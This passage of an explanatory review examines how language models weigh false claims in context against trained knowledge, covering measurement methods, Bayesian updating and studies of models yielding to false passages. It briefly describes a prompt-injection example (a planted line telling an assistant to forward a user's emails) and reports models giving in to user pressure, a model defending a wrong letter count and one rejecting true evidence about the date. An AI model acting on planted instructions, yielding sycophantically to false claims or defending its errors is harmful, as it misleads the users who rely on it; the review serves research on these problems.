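# What makes a false claim in context persuasive to a language model

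## What does it mean for a language model to accept a false claim?

A large language model is a computer program that learns from a very large body of text and then writes text in reply to its input. It can draw on two sources of information when it answers a question. The first is its parametric knowledge, which is what it learned in training and can state without being given a document. (Parameters are the numbers inside the model that training adjusts.) The second is the context, which is all the text the model receives as input, including the user's message, earlier turns of the conversation, documents, search results and the output of any tools. The context usually agrees with what the model learned or adds to it. Sometimes the context is wrong, and the model may repeat the error or act on it.

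*Authority Bias in Language Models* (Kumar and Chopra, 2026) gives a simple example. A user asks an assistant when a museum closes, and the model has the right answer, 5 pm, from training. It then runs a web search, which returns a page giving a "verified" closing time of 6 pm, and the model changes its answer to match. The search tool worked as it should, but the search step, which was supposed to ground the answer in evidence, introduced the mistake.

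The model has accepted the false claim in that it answers as if the claim were true. Planning the user's afternoon around a 6 pm closing, or rating the 6 pm claim as credible, would also count as acceptance. Acceptance describes the model's behaviour and leaves open what happens inside it. It also differs from obeying a hidden command. If someone had planted a line on the page telling the assistant to forward the user's emails, that would be prompt injection, an attack that works through instructions. The false closing time contains no instruction and only changes the information available to the model.

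Assistants often receive such pages because many of them use retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system fetches documents and places them in the context before the model answers. This is useful because facts such as museum hours can change after training ends.

When the page contradicts the model's memory, researchers call it a knowledge conflict. Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025), in *Task Matters*, follow an earlier survey by Xu and colleagues in dividing these conflicts into three kinds:

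- **Context-memory conflict** (text against memory): the page gives 6 pm and the model learned 5 pm.
- **Inter-context conflict** (text against text): one page in the context gives 5 pm and another gives 6 pm.
- **Intra-memory conflict** (memory against itself): the model answers 5 pm to "When does the museum close?" and 6 pm to "How late can I stay?". *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) attributes this mainly to conflicting information in the training data.

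Most experiments on false claims use a text that contradicts the model's memory, but models also have trouble when texts contradict each other. *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) collects 5,781 conflicts of this kind. In about a thousand of them, one side was misinformation, and the best of the seven models tested, GPT-5, found the right answer to those 61.5% of the time. A model's memory can also conflict with itself, and it is hard to say that a model "knows" the closing time if its answer depends on how someone phrases the question.

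Researchers usually create the conflicts they study by swapping a name in a passage or having another model write a false passage. Augenstein (2025), in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, warns that such conflicts are rare in the documents real searches return and that artificial data sets exaggerate their effect. The rates in this literature measure how models respond to a conflict and are a poor guide to how often models encounter one.

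### Measuring acceptance

The most common measure is the flip rate, the share of a model's correct answers that it replaces with a false claim when that claim appears in context. Suppose a researcher asks a model for the closing times of 200 museums, with no documents, and it gets 150 right. The researcher then asks again, each time adding a page with a wrong time. For the 150 museums it first got right, the model now gives the page's time for 90, the correct time for 48, and some other wrong time for 12. The flip rate is 90 out of 150, or 60%. It excludes the 50 museums the model first got wrong. If the model also repeats the page's time for 40 of those, it follows the page on 130 of 200 questions, or 65%, but that figure includes cases where the model had not answered correctly before and used the only information provided.

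Kumar and Chopra compute their flip rate on the first pattern, using only questions the model answered correctly without the misleading note. They also let the model answer freely, because multiple-choice questions may measure whether a model recognises a test. Other papers use similar terms for different measures. The "gullibility" score in *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (2025) counts every correct answer that turns wrong, which would be 102 out of 150, or 68%, in the museum example. *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate* (2026) uses "flip rate" for any revision, including from a wrong answer to the right one, and then reports the two directions separately.

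A model that ignored every document would have a flip rate of zero, but it would also miss true updates, such as a change in a museum's hours, so a low flip rate isn't good in itself. *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* therefore measures both gullibility and receptiveness, the share of initially wrong answers that the model corrects under persuasion towards the truth. The flip rate also doesn't measure whether the model warns the user about a conflict. "It closes at 6 pm" and "The page gives 6 pm, though I had 5 pm" may both count as flips, but the second is a much better answer. In *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026), where the method had models state what the text held, what they knew and whether the two clashed, 49.7% of the remaining wrong answers from a Qwen model and 38.3% from a Llama model included such a warning.

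When two texts disagree, researchers can measure how persuasive each one is by its win rate. Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, gathered web passages on contentious yes-or-no questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer. They showed a model one passage from each side and recorded which side its answer agreed with. A passage's win rate is the share of these comparisons in which the model sided with it. Each passage was compared with at least five opposing passages, in both orders, because order can sway the answer. Win rates are useful for finding out what makes one text more persuasive than another. They can't show whether the model would have rejected both, because the prompt told it to use only the information supplied, and a passage may win only because its rival is worse. Many of the questions also have no settled answer,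 so a win doesn't necessarily mean the model accepted a false claim.

A model can also move towards a false claim without changing its answer. Language models work by assigning probabilities to possible continuations, and Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, measure how far a piece of context shifts those probabilities. For a context *c*, a question *q* and possible answers *a*, their persuasion score is

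$$\psi(c,q)=\sum_a p(a\mid c,q)\,\log\frac{p(a\mid c,q)}{p(a\mid q)}$$

The score is zero if the context leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, and it grows as they move further from their original values. Suppose a model gives 5 pm a probability of 90% and 6 pm a probability of 10%, and the false page changes these to 40% and 60%. The score is about 0.75 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). But the score doesn't distinguish a move toward the false claim from a move toward the truth. If the model had been evenly split and a *correct* page moved it to 99% for 5 pm, the score would be about 0.64, nearly as high, although the model had accepted no falsehood. The score also tracks visible answers only loosely. In a test on one Pythia model, contexts that made the model adopt their answer had significantly higher scores than contexts that left its answer unchanged on 59% of topics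 with open questions and 34% with yes-or-no questions. Calculating the score also requires access to the model's probabilities, which makes it awkward to use on many commercial systems.

The last common measure is to ask the model how strongly it believes the claim. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Facade of Truth*, had models rate false claims from 1 ("strongly disbelieve") to 5 ("strongly believe"), first alone and then with fabricated evidence. On the subtlest claims, GPT-5's average rose from 1.94 to 3.91. Ratings capture partial shifts that a flip rate would miss, and anyone can collect them. But an average hides the spread. An average of 3 may mean the model was unsure about most claims, or that it firmly rejected half and fully accepted the rest. Ratings may also fail to predict what a model does. When Wan, Wallace and Klein asked models to rate how convincing single passages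 were, the ratings bore little relation to which passages the models' answers followed when passages conflicted. Those models dated from 2023 or earlier, and they were rating passages rather than their belief in a claim, but the result is still a reason not to assume that a model that rates a claim 4 will act on it.

### Acceptance as obedience

Suppose the user pastes in the page and asks, "Based only on this document, when does the museum close?" The correct reply is now 6 pm. A model that replies 5 pm has failed to do what the user asked, even though 5 pm is true. Someone summarising a bad article or checking what a contract states needs this kind of literal reading. The prompts in *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) make this explicit with the instruction "Do not add your own knowledge or judgment."

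Some research counts accepting a false claim as the correct response. FaithEval is a benchmark of 4,992 questions with accompanying texts, some of which contain plain falsehoods, such as the claim that wood is magnetic. According to *aiXamine* (2025), a model passes those items by following the false premise. *HalluLens* (2025) reports that models often fall back on common sense instead, which the benchmark counts as an error. *FIDES* (2026) likewise treats a fall in accuracy on altered passages as a "faithfulness failure", and *Faithfulness-QA* (2026) supplies 99,094 altered examples for training models to stick to the text and testing whether they do. So one group of researchers is trying to produce the behaviour that another group reports as a weakness, because the two groups want the model to do different jobs.

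Some evidence suggests that language models contain something like a switch between answering from the context and answering from what they learned in training. In *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, Minder, Du and colleagues (2024) gave models a false sentence, such as "The capital of France is London", and a question about it, with the instruction "Only listen to the context" or "Ignore the context". After training on this task, versions of Llama, Mistral and Gemma followed both instructions with 85–95% accuracy. The researchers then found a single direction in each model's internal activity that encoded which source the model was using, and they could change the model's answer by adjusting it. The same direction worked in versions of the models without this training, on prompts without an instruction about which source to use. This fits the idea that a model can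 repeat a falsehood while the true answer remains available to it. However, the models were small and the questions were simple.

Sun and colleagues made the most careful study of what the task does. They first worked out what each of six models believed, by asking about candidate answers in several phrasings and keeping a question only if the model consistently accepted one answer and rejected the alternative. GPT-5.2 passed this filter on 7,250 questions, the small OLMo2-7B on just 177. For each question they prepared a passage that agreed with the model, one that contradicted it plausibly and one that contradicted it implausibly. They then set five tasks:

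- copy out the sentence that answers the question;
- answer from the passage alone;
- ignore the passage and answer from your own knowledge;
- combine the passage with your own knowledge;
- read two conflicting passages and report both answers.

Contradiction between the passage and the model's knowledge made little difference to copying, but it lowered scores on tasks that required knowledge, whether the model was told to ignore the passage or to use only the passage. When told to ignore the passage, GPT-5.2 scored 89.2% if the passage agreed with its knowledge, 71.8% if the passage implausibly disagreed, and 33.7% if it plausibly disagreed. When told to use only the passage, it scored about 31 points lower if the passage implausibly disagreed than if it agreed. Instructions mattered, but the model was still influenced by the source it was told not to use. Stricter wording did not fix this.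 Changing "Try to answer based on" to "You MUST strictly and exclusively use" raised Mistral-7B's accuracy on the own-knowledge task from 18.5% to 23.1% when the passage plausibly disagreed, and OLMo2-7B's average score across the tasks fell.

The leak also affected grading. GPT-4o's task was to mark an answer against a reference, not to check the facts. It rejected an answer that matched the reference because the answer also repeated the source passage's advice to put motor oil on a sore tooth.

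The plausible contradictions in this design came from data sets in which a question has more than one defensible answer, so a model that switched answers had not always accepted a false claim.

Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, ran a blunter test with false statements, asking five models 100 factual questions under two instructions, for 1,000 calls in all. Both prompts for a question included the same false sentence, such as one naming the wrong director for a film. One prompt began "Based ONLY on the following document, answer the question." The other asked the model to answer from its own knowledge and added that the document "may contain errors". The table gives the share of answers that followed the false sentence.

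| Model | Told to use only the document | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 12% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 100% | 51% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 100% | 71% |

No other change in the study had an effect this large. Without any instruction, most of the models followed a single false sentence nearly every time, so their default results were similar to those in the first column. Much of what looks like gullibility in GPT-5.5, Claude and Gemini seems to be a guess about what the user wants.

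The result should be discounted somewhat because the second prompt both asked for the model's own knowledge and warned of errors, and the warning may explain part of the effect. Jeripity Venkata also did not limit the test to facts the models knew. On the larger set of 450 questions used elsewhere in the study, the models answered between 40% and 62% correctly with no document present, and DeepSeek, which followed the false sentence most often, had the lowest score. Some of DeepSeek's 71% may come from questions where it had no answer of its own and took the one it was given. The material probably also explains part of the contrast with GPT-5.2's poor performance in *Task Matters*, since a single invented sentence under a warning is easier to set aside than a realistic passage offering a defensible answer.

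A smaller test suggests the same conclusion. In *How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions* (2026), telling Qwen3-8B to rely only on itself raised its score for resisting wrong assertions from 0.453 to 0.565, without making it less receptive to correct ones. Telling it to rely only on the user lowered the score to 0.332.

Obedience can't fully explain why models accept false claims, because Llama, DeepSeek and GPT-5.2 all kept following text that they had been told to set aside. Those cases are better candidates for persuasion than the near-total acceptance under "use only the document". The first thing to check about any acceptance rate is therefore what the researchers asked the model to do, and the second is whether they showed that it knew the truth beforehand. If the model never knew when the museum closed, its answer of 6 pm shows only that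 it read the page. *Choosing a Side is not Enough* (2026) faults earlier work for not establishing this prior knowledge.

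## How much should a model trust a claim it reads?

Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability theory, gives a way to work out how far a piece of evidence should change someone's mind. It is easiest to use with odds, which compare the chance that a claim is true with the chance that it is false. A 5% chance of being true is odds of 1 to 19. For a claim *H* and evidence *E*, the rule is

$$\frac{P(H\mid E)}{P(\text{not }H\mid E)}=\frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not }H)}\times\frac{P(E\mid H)}{P(E\mid \text{not }H)}$$

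The last fraction is the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. The new odds are the old odds multiplied by this ratio.

Suppose the model in the museum example assigns a 5% chance to the closing time having moved from 5 pm to 6 pm. It then reads a listings page that gives 6 pm. The page would give 6 pm 90% of the time if that were the right time and 5% of the time if it weren't, so the likelihood ratio is 90 / 5 = 18. The odds rise from 1:19 to 18:19, and the chance that the museum closes at 6 pm rises from 5% to about 49%. The chance is still below half, even with such a good source, because the claim was improbable to begin with. A sensible reply would give the user both times.

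If a second page of the same quality independently gives 6 pm, the odds become 324 to 19, or about 94%. If the second page copied the first, it adds no evidence, because it would give 6 pm whether or not that was correct. If there is a 50% chance that the second page is a copy, the probability rises to only about 63%. Experiments on repetition test whether models distinguish independent sources from copies.

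The starting probability matters as much as the source. Opening hours change much more often than the capital of France. If a model gives the claim that London is the capital of France a one-in-a-million chance, the same listings page should raise that to only about one in 56,000. The right flip rate therefore depends on the questions, and should be close to zero for capital cities but not for opening hours.

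In practice, the model has to estimate figures such as the 5% chance that a page gives 6 pm in error, using what it has learned about similar pages. The rule is therefore more useful for checking whether a model's trust moves in the right direction, and by roughly the right amount, than for finding an exact number.

### Detail and expertise

Each detail added to a claim is another thing that could be wrong. Suppose the listings page adds that the new hours began on 1 March, after the city council paid for two more guards. If those details are both right half the time when the 6 pm closing is real, the whole story has about a 24% chance of being true, compared with 49% for the closing time alone.

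But the details can also be evidence for the closing time, because someone who has checked it is more likely to know them. If 30% of pages with the right time include details like these and only 3% of pages with the wrong time do, the details have a likelihood ratio of 10, and the chance of a 6 pm closing rises from 49% to about 90%. If people who write false pages invent details just as often, the ratio is 1 and the chance stays at 49%. Anyone can now use a language model to invent a council vote in seconds, so details on an anonymous page should probably count for less than they used to.

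An expert's statement is likewise stronger evidence if the expert is less likely to make it when it is false. The museum's front desk might say 6 pm 98% of the time if that is the closing time and 1% of the time if it isn't. With that likelihood ratio of 98, a single phone call would raise the chance that the museum closes at 6 pm from 5% to about 84%. A professor of art history who has never visited the museum may know no more about its hours than anyone else. Anyone can type "verified" on a page, and the word helps only if accurate pages carry it more often than inaccurate ones.

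### Gullibility and over-scepticism

A model can be too ready to accept false claims (gullibility) or to reject true ones (over-scepticism). Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study perception, separates the ability to tell two things apart from the willingness to say yes.

Imagine that a researcher gives two models a mixture of true and false claims. One model is trusting and the other is wary.

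| | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Discrimination (*d′*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting model | 95% | 60% | 1.4 |
| Wary model | 70% | 35% | 0.9 |

The last column measures how well each model tells true claims from false ones:

$$d' = z(\text{true claims accepted}) - z(\text{false claims accepted})$$

Here *z* converts a percentage into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations. For the trusting model, 95% becomes 1.64 and 60% becomes 0.25, a difference of about 1.4. For the wary model, 70% becomes 0.52 and 35% becomes −0.39, a difference of about 0.9.

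The wary model is worse at telling true claims from false ones, although it looks safer because it accepts fewer false ones. If the trusting model became cautious enough to accept only 35% of false claims, as the wary model does, with no change in its ability to discriminate, it would still accept about 84% of true claims, compared with the wary model's 70%.

The formula behind this comparison assumes that the apparent credibility of true claims and of false claims follows two bell curves of equal width. Subtraction instead gives a tie, since both models accept true claims 35 percentage points more often than false ones. A researcher could check the assumption by making each model more or less cautious, for example with different instructions, and recording both acceptance rates each time.

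Which model is better also depends on how many of the claims it will read are true. If 90 out of 100 are true, the trusting model would make about 10 or 11 mistakes and the wary model about 30. If only 20 are true, the trusting model would make 49 mistakes and the wary model 34. With an even split, they would do equally well. These totals count both kinds of mistake as equally bad, which they often aren't. Accepting a false drug dose could kill someone, which is far worse than someone losing an hour at a museum because the model rejected a true closing time.

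Models are sometimes too sceptical of true claims. In November 2025, Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, described trying Google's Gemini 3 shortly before its release. The model would not accept that the year was 2025. When he showed it articles and images, it dismissed them as AI-generated fakes. It accepted the date only after he turned on its search tool.

If a model thinks someone is trying to trick it, it will expect to see convincing articles whether or not the date is real. By Bayes' rule, the likelihood ratio is then close to 1, so more articles of the same kind won't persuade it. The mistake is in the model's starting probabilities. It should expect the present to be later than anything it learned about, and to read news it has never seen, because companies release models months after the training data ends and people go on using them long after that.

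Models can also reject true corrections of their own mistakes. *ChatGPT Straight Up Tries to Gaslight User* (Landymore, 2026) describes a viral video in which ChatGPT miscounted the letter *e* in a word and defended its answer when the user challenged it. Old training data can't explain that error, since the word was in the model's context. Both cases are anecdotes, and people share such conversations because they are odd, so these two don't show how often models reject true claims.

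### Do models update as the rule requires?

In *From Evidence to Belief*, Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025) tested whether models correctly adjust their confidence in a claim, raising it for supporting evidence, lowering it for opposing evidence and leaving it unchanged for irrelevant evidence. They gave GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o questions on science, trivia and arithmetic with different kinds of text, and asked for an answer and a confidence level. The table shows GPT-4o's results on the science questions.

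| Text supplied with the question | Average confidence | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.5% | 73.0% |
| Correct passage | 98.6% | 91.5% |
| Correct passage with about half its sentences removed | 94.8% | 82.0% |
| Correct passage plus conflicting sentences | 97.7% | 90.5% |
| Conflicting sentences only | 87.5% | 67.5% |
| Passage belonging to another question | 86.1% | 70.0% |
| Right answer, reached by a guess or a vague memory | 90.2% | 88.0% |

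Correct passages raised confidence, as they should. Conflicting passages lowered accuracy in both models, but only GPT-4o's confidence fell by a statistically significant amount. On the arithmetic questions, conflicting text raised GPT-3.5's average confidence from 74% to 93% while its accuracy fell from 8% to 2%. Irrelevant passages also cut GPT-3.5's accuracy on science from 67% to 53%. Passages from a different field did less harm than passages on a similar subject, perhaps because they were easier to ignore.

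Kim and colleagues conclude that the models handle supporting evidence well but mostly fail the tests with conflicting evidence and irrelevant text. The result for conflicting evidence is less clear, because the models reported their confidence in whatever answer they gave, and that answer could change. A model fully persuaded by a false passage would switch to the false answer and might reasonably be very confident in it. A cleaner test would ask for the probability of one fixed claim before and after the model reads the passage. The failure on irrelevant text is harder to explain away, because a passage about something else gives no reason to change an answer.

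The lucky guesses can also be interpreted in more than one way. The researchers take them as evidence that models don't detect when a text is unreliable, since the models often adopted the answer in it. But GPT-4o was less confident with a guess than with a proper passage, and its 90% confidence was close to its 88% accuracy. Every guess in the test was right, so a model that followed one always answered correctly.

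In another part of the study, both texts in a pair contained the right answer, but one was stronger evidence because it came from a more reputable source, gave more detail, was more recent, or described a controlled experiment instead of an eyewitness account. The two models reported higher confidence with the stronger text, but they were less accurate with it when the difference was in the source or the amount of detail. The researchers suggest that extra detail may make the answer harder to find. Both models are now old, and newer ones may behave differently.

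Testing whether a model updates by the right amount is harder, because most claims have no agreed likelihood ratio. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, got around this by asking about a coin with an unknown bias. If every bias is equally likely at the start, and the coin has landed heads *k* times in *n* tosses, Bayes' rule gives the chance of heads on the next toss as

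$$p=\frac{k+1}{n+2}$$

Someone who has seen 4 heads in 8 tosses and someone who has seen 32 heads in 64 should both estimate a 50% chance of heads. Now suppose each sees 16 more tosses, 12 of them heads. The person with less evidence should move to 65%, and the other to only 55%. The size of the move shows how much evidence the earlier belief was worth.

The researchers gave nine open-weight models the results of 64 coin tosses. Some prompts listed every toss, and others stated only the number of heads and tails. Both contain the same evidence, so both should count as 64 tosses. The models treated the full list as worth between 20 and 53 tosses, and the summary as worth between 9 and 151. The largest models, with up to 397 billion parameters, came no closer to 64 than the smallest, with 8 billion.

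The errors went in both directions, even when a model started with the same estimate after a summary as after a full list. In four of the six models tested this way, 16 new tosses moved the estimate 1.6 to 2.2 times as far after the summary as after the full list. In a fifth model, they moved it farther after the full list. The results also depended on how the question was asked. Qwen3.5-397B treated the summary as worth 9 tosses when asked to predict the next hundred tosses and 25 when asked about the next one.

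Layout could make a model miss new evidence almost entirely. When Li and colleagues put 16 new tosses on the same line as the 64 old ones, Llama-3.1-8B's prediction of the next toss didn't respond to them, and Qwen3-8B's moved less than half as far as Bayes' rule requires. Stating the new tosses as a count moved the models' estimates about twice as far as writing them out. If the same holds for ordinary documents, a summary of the evidence could persuade a model more than the evidence itself.

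In one version of the test, a source with a track record of 95% or 55% accuracy told the model the coin's chance of landing heads. A good reasoner would give the less accurate source less weight from the start, and would drop either report once the tosses clearly contradicted it. Of the six models, only Qwen3-32B did both. When asked to predict a hundred tosses, Llama-3.1-8B stuck to the source's figure however the coin landed. The other five gave the report as much weight as 11 to 288 tosses.

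Three of the Qwen models did much better when they wrote out their reasoning before answering. They wrote down the old counts, added the new ones and worked from the total. They then gave the 64 tosses the weight of 58 to 67 tosses, whether the tosses were summarized or listed in full. If a model miscounted, it based its answer on the wrong count. Among commercial models, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 treated both forms as worth about 64 tosses, while GPT-6 Sol gave the summary only 55% to 73% of the weight of the full list.

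These results suggest that some current models can follow Bayes' rule when the evidence comes as numbers they can add up. A web page about a museum has no such numbers, so a model first has to judge how reliable the page is and whether other pages copied it. If that judgement is wrong, careful arithmetic won't help.

### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish documents on how their models should behave. Much of their guidance on outside text is about whose instructions a model should follow.

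Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec* quotes a rule from the first version of OpenAI's Model Spec, published in 2024, that models should assume quoted text, attachments and tool outputs contain untrusted data. Models should treat any instructions in such text as information and not obey them. This rule defends against prompt injection, but it gives a model little help in deciding whether the information is right.

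OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, which announced the change, explains that models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't address. The new version's section "Consider context carefully" covers memories, earlier conversations, files and tool results. According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a model "should not use or mention context merely because it is available". It should weigh the benefit of using the information against the risks, such as the information being out of date or the model having misunderstood it. It should also keep what a user said separate from what it inferred, and state its assumptions or ask when something is unclear or sensitive, or when a mistake would have serious consequences.

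In one of KIberblick's examples, an agent pays invoices automatically but asks first if the bank details have changed. Fraudsters often send false bank details, and the agent may have no way to tell whether a change is real, but it doesn't need to, because asking takes little effort. If the agent were 94% sure that the new details were genuine, paying a €50,000 invoice would still carry an expected loss of €3,000. Being 94% sure of a museum's closing time would be enough. Bayes' rule gives the probability that a claim is true, but how sure a model should be before acting on it also depends on how much harm a mistake would do.

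In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compares the new spec with the old one. How models should rank instructions is "fundamentally unchanged", but the list of risks now includes manipulation by third parties, which could cover a planted false document. Mowshowitz's main criticism is that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't teach a model what to do in hard cases. A plausible page that contradicts the model's memory is often one of these.

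The January 2026 version of *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic uses to train its Claude models, asks Claude to take instructions from Anthropic, from businesses that build on Claude, and from users. Claude should treat instructions in documents, search results or tool outputs as information to consider. It should also be calibrated, meaning that its confidence should match the evidence, and should trust a channel of information only as far as the channel is secure. Anthropic leaves some specific matters, including how Claude should work with particular tools, to separate guidelines.

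Trusting more secure channels more fits Bayes' rule well. A page that anyone can edit is more likely to carry a false closing time than one that only the museum can edit, so a claim on it should get a lower likelihood ratio. But security protects only against tampering, and the museum's own page may be secure but still show the wrong closing time because it is a year out of date.

Published rules also don't guarantee behaviour. OpenAI acknowledges, in a passage that KIberblick quotes, that its models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) presents the document as partly a target. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models from six developers against more than a hundred published statements about behaviour, with the developers' own models as judges, and found gaps in compliance of up to 20%. The test predates the current versions of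 both documents and measured compliance in general, so it is still unclear how well models follow the rules on trusting what they read.

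## When does a model's own knowledge win over the text?

Two early studies had nearly opposite results. In 2021, researchers reported that models often ignored the passage in front of them and repeated what they had learned in training. In 2023, another group reported that models followed almost any well-written passage, even when it contradicted what they had learned. According to Jeripity Venkata, models kept the trained answer about 47% of the time in the older study and followed the passage about 96% of the time in the newer one. Both figures simplify a wide range of results, but the difference is real, and much of it comes from how the researchers made their false passages.

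### Swapped names and fresh passages

Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, started with questions and passages that answered them correctly. A program then replaced the answer throughout each passage with another name of the same type. One altered passage stated that the United States declared war on Taiwan on 6 April 1917, and the question asked whom the US fought in the First World War. The researchers kept only the questions that the model had answered correctly from the original passage, and calculated a memorization ratio:

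$$M_R=\frac{p_o}{p_o+p_s}$$

Here *p*ₒ is the share of questions on which the model still gave the original answer (Germany), and *p*ₛ is the share on which it gave the substitute (Taiwan). The ratio leaves out all other answers, which the altered passages often led the model to give. So a ratio of 47% doesn't mean that the model followed the passage on the other 53% of questions.

The ratio also depended on whether the model had been trained on the question. For one version of T5, an older Google model, it was 29.5% on questions used to train it and 1.5% on new questions whose answers had not come up in that training. On the training questions, the ratio rose from under 15% to at least 50% as the models grew from 60 million to 11 billion parameters. Much of the tendency to keep an answer that contradicted the text therefore came from having been trained on that answer. The ratio was also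 higher if the passages used in training had often been irrelevant, which gave the model reason to rely on passages less.

In *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) asked each model a question and had it explain its answer. They then had ChatGPT write a passage supporting a different answer. One passage names Néma as the capital of the Kingdom of France, cites the French government's website and describes the royal palace there. The researchers dropped passages that didn't clearly support their answer, and questions on which the model didn't stick to its answer when shown its own explanation again. When ChatGPT saw only two passages, both contradicting its answer, it kept that answer 3.7% of the time, which seems to be the source of the 96% figure. Across all eight models, the rate on the same set of questions ranged from 1.7% to 15.8%. On a set of yes-or-no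 reasoning questions, one small model, Vicuna-7B, kept its own answer 44.9% of the time.

Xie and colleagues also gave the same models passages with swapped names, and the models went back to their own answers much more often, probably because the rest of each passage still fit the original name. In one example, the altered text gave London as the capital of the USA but still mentioned the Washington Monument, and ChatGPT answered "Washington D.C." Larger models kept their own answers in these passages more often than smaller ones from the same family, perhaps because they were better at detecting the mismatch. Augenstein adds that models reject the text they are given less often with real documents than in artificial tests.

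Coherence may not explain the whole difference, because a fresh passage is also often longer than a swapped one and gives more reasons to believe the claim. The 96% also includes cases where the model was right to follow the passage, because when a model's first answer was wrong, Xie and colleagues used the right answer for the opposing passage. Before they filtered the questions, ChatGPT had got about as many wrong (44.4%) as right (44.6%).

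The models kept their own answers much more often when they also saw a passage that agreed with them. GPT-4 kept its answer 8.9% of the time against two opposing passages, but 65.4% of the time with one passage on each side. For ChatGPT, a bare answer worked about as well as a full supporting passage. When Xie and colleagues cut the supporting passage down to a bare answer, ChatGPT kept its own answer 43.9% of the time, compared with 42.7% before the cut. When they cut down the opposing passage in the same way, the share of questions on which ChatGPT chose the opposing answer fell from 56.7% to 18.8%.

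### A false sentence against an earlier answer

A bare false sentence can still win if the context contains nothing else. Jeripity Venkata gave five models 450 questions, mostly about films, books and other creative works, with a false sentence before each question. The study compared three ways of presenting it:

- **Alone:** the false sentence, then the question.
- **With a reminder:** the words "You said", the answer the model had given earlier, the false sentence and the question, all in one message.
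- **After the model's own answer:** a two-turn conversation in which the model's earlier answer appears as its own reply. The user then writes "New source disagrees", followed by the false sentence and the question.

The table shows how often each model gave the false answer.

| Model | Alone | With a reminder | After its own answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99% | 94% | 85% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 98% | 84% |
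| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 98% | 97% | 96% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96% | 80% | 53% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 85% | 70% | 73% |

Jeripity Venkata argues that earlier researchers had compared different situations without realising it. The quality of a document matters most when the model sees only that document, but how well the model knows the fact matters most once it has given its own answer. An instruction about which source to use can override both. On this account, Claude and GPT-5.5 treated "You said" as just another statement by the user, but when the answer was in their own earlier turn, their knowledge competed with the false sentence.

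Models almost always accepted a lone false sentence, but this is weak evidence that it persuaded them, because a model may take the sentence as a premise, as in a school comprehension exercise. Claude, GPT-5.5 and Gemini rarely followed the sentence when the prompt asked for their own knowledge.

The drop after the model's own answer is also hard to interpret, because the two-turn version added the words "New source disagrees". Neither of the other versions signals a dispute so plainly, so some of the drop may come from this warning rather than the earlier answer. Rerunning the two-turn version without those words would separate the two explanations. DeepSeek's 53% is misleading because the model gave neither answer in about a quarter of cases, often by hedging, so it kept its trained answer only about a fifth of the time.

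The rates in the table include questions that the models couldn't answer to begin with, so they don't measure how often a model abandoned a correct answer. For the version with a reminder, Jeripity Venkata separately reports results for questions the model had first answered correctly. On those, GPT-5.5 switched to the false answer 98% of the time, Gemini 96%, Claude 93%, DeepSeek 78% and Llama 57%. Not knowing the answers therefore can't explain why the three commercial models switched so often.

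Jeripity Venkata also reports that some of the false answers were impossible, because a program picked them at random from answers to similar questions. One made Shamshi-Adad I, an Assyrian king from about 1800 BCE, the father of the American senator Rand Paul. Another named John Farrow, who died more than forty years before the series began, as the director of *Breaking Bad*. A model may have rejected these because they were absurd, without relying on any firm memory of the right answer. Llama resisted the lone false sentence on 60 questions. Some of those had absurd false answers like these, and most of the rest were questions it had answered correctly.

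*Knowledge After Collapse* (Dutta, Patil and Bajaj, 2026) used a stricter test of what a model knew, including a question only if the model answered it correctly in two different wordings. A simulated user then contradicted the model for up to four turns, first by disagreeing, then by sounding confident, insisting and appealing to authority. The eight models, all small enough to run on a personal computer, adopted the false answer on 52% to 96% of these questions. Sycophancy probably accounts for part of this, since the pressure came from a user, but the result shows that answering a question correctly twice gives a model little protection against a false claim.

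A model can give in to a false claim and still be able to recall the correct answer. Dutta and colleagues took 46 conversations in which Llama 3.2 3B had adopted a false answer and asked the question again, telling the model to use its own knowledge and disregard earlier claims. It got 16 right with the full conversation in context and 42 right with only a neutral acknowledgement before the question. The user's pressure and the model's own concession probably don't explain the whole gap, because the model still got only 23 right when the researchers deleted all the pressure and kept its original correct answer. The instruction to disregard earlier claims may have led it to discard that answer too. The Qwen and DeepSeek models in the same test showed no statistically reliable difference between the full and neutral histories.

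### How well the model knows the fact

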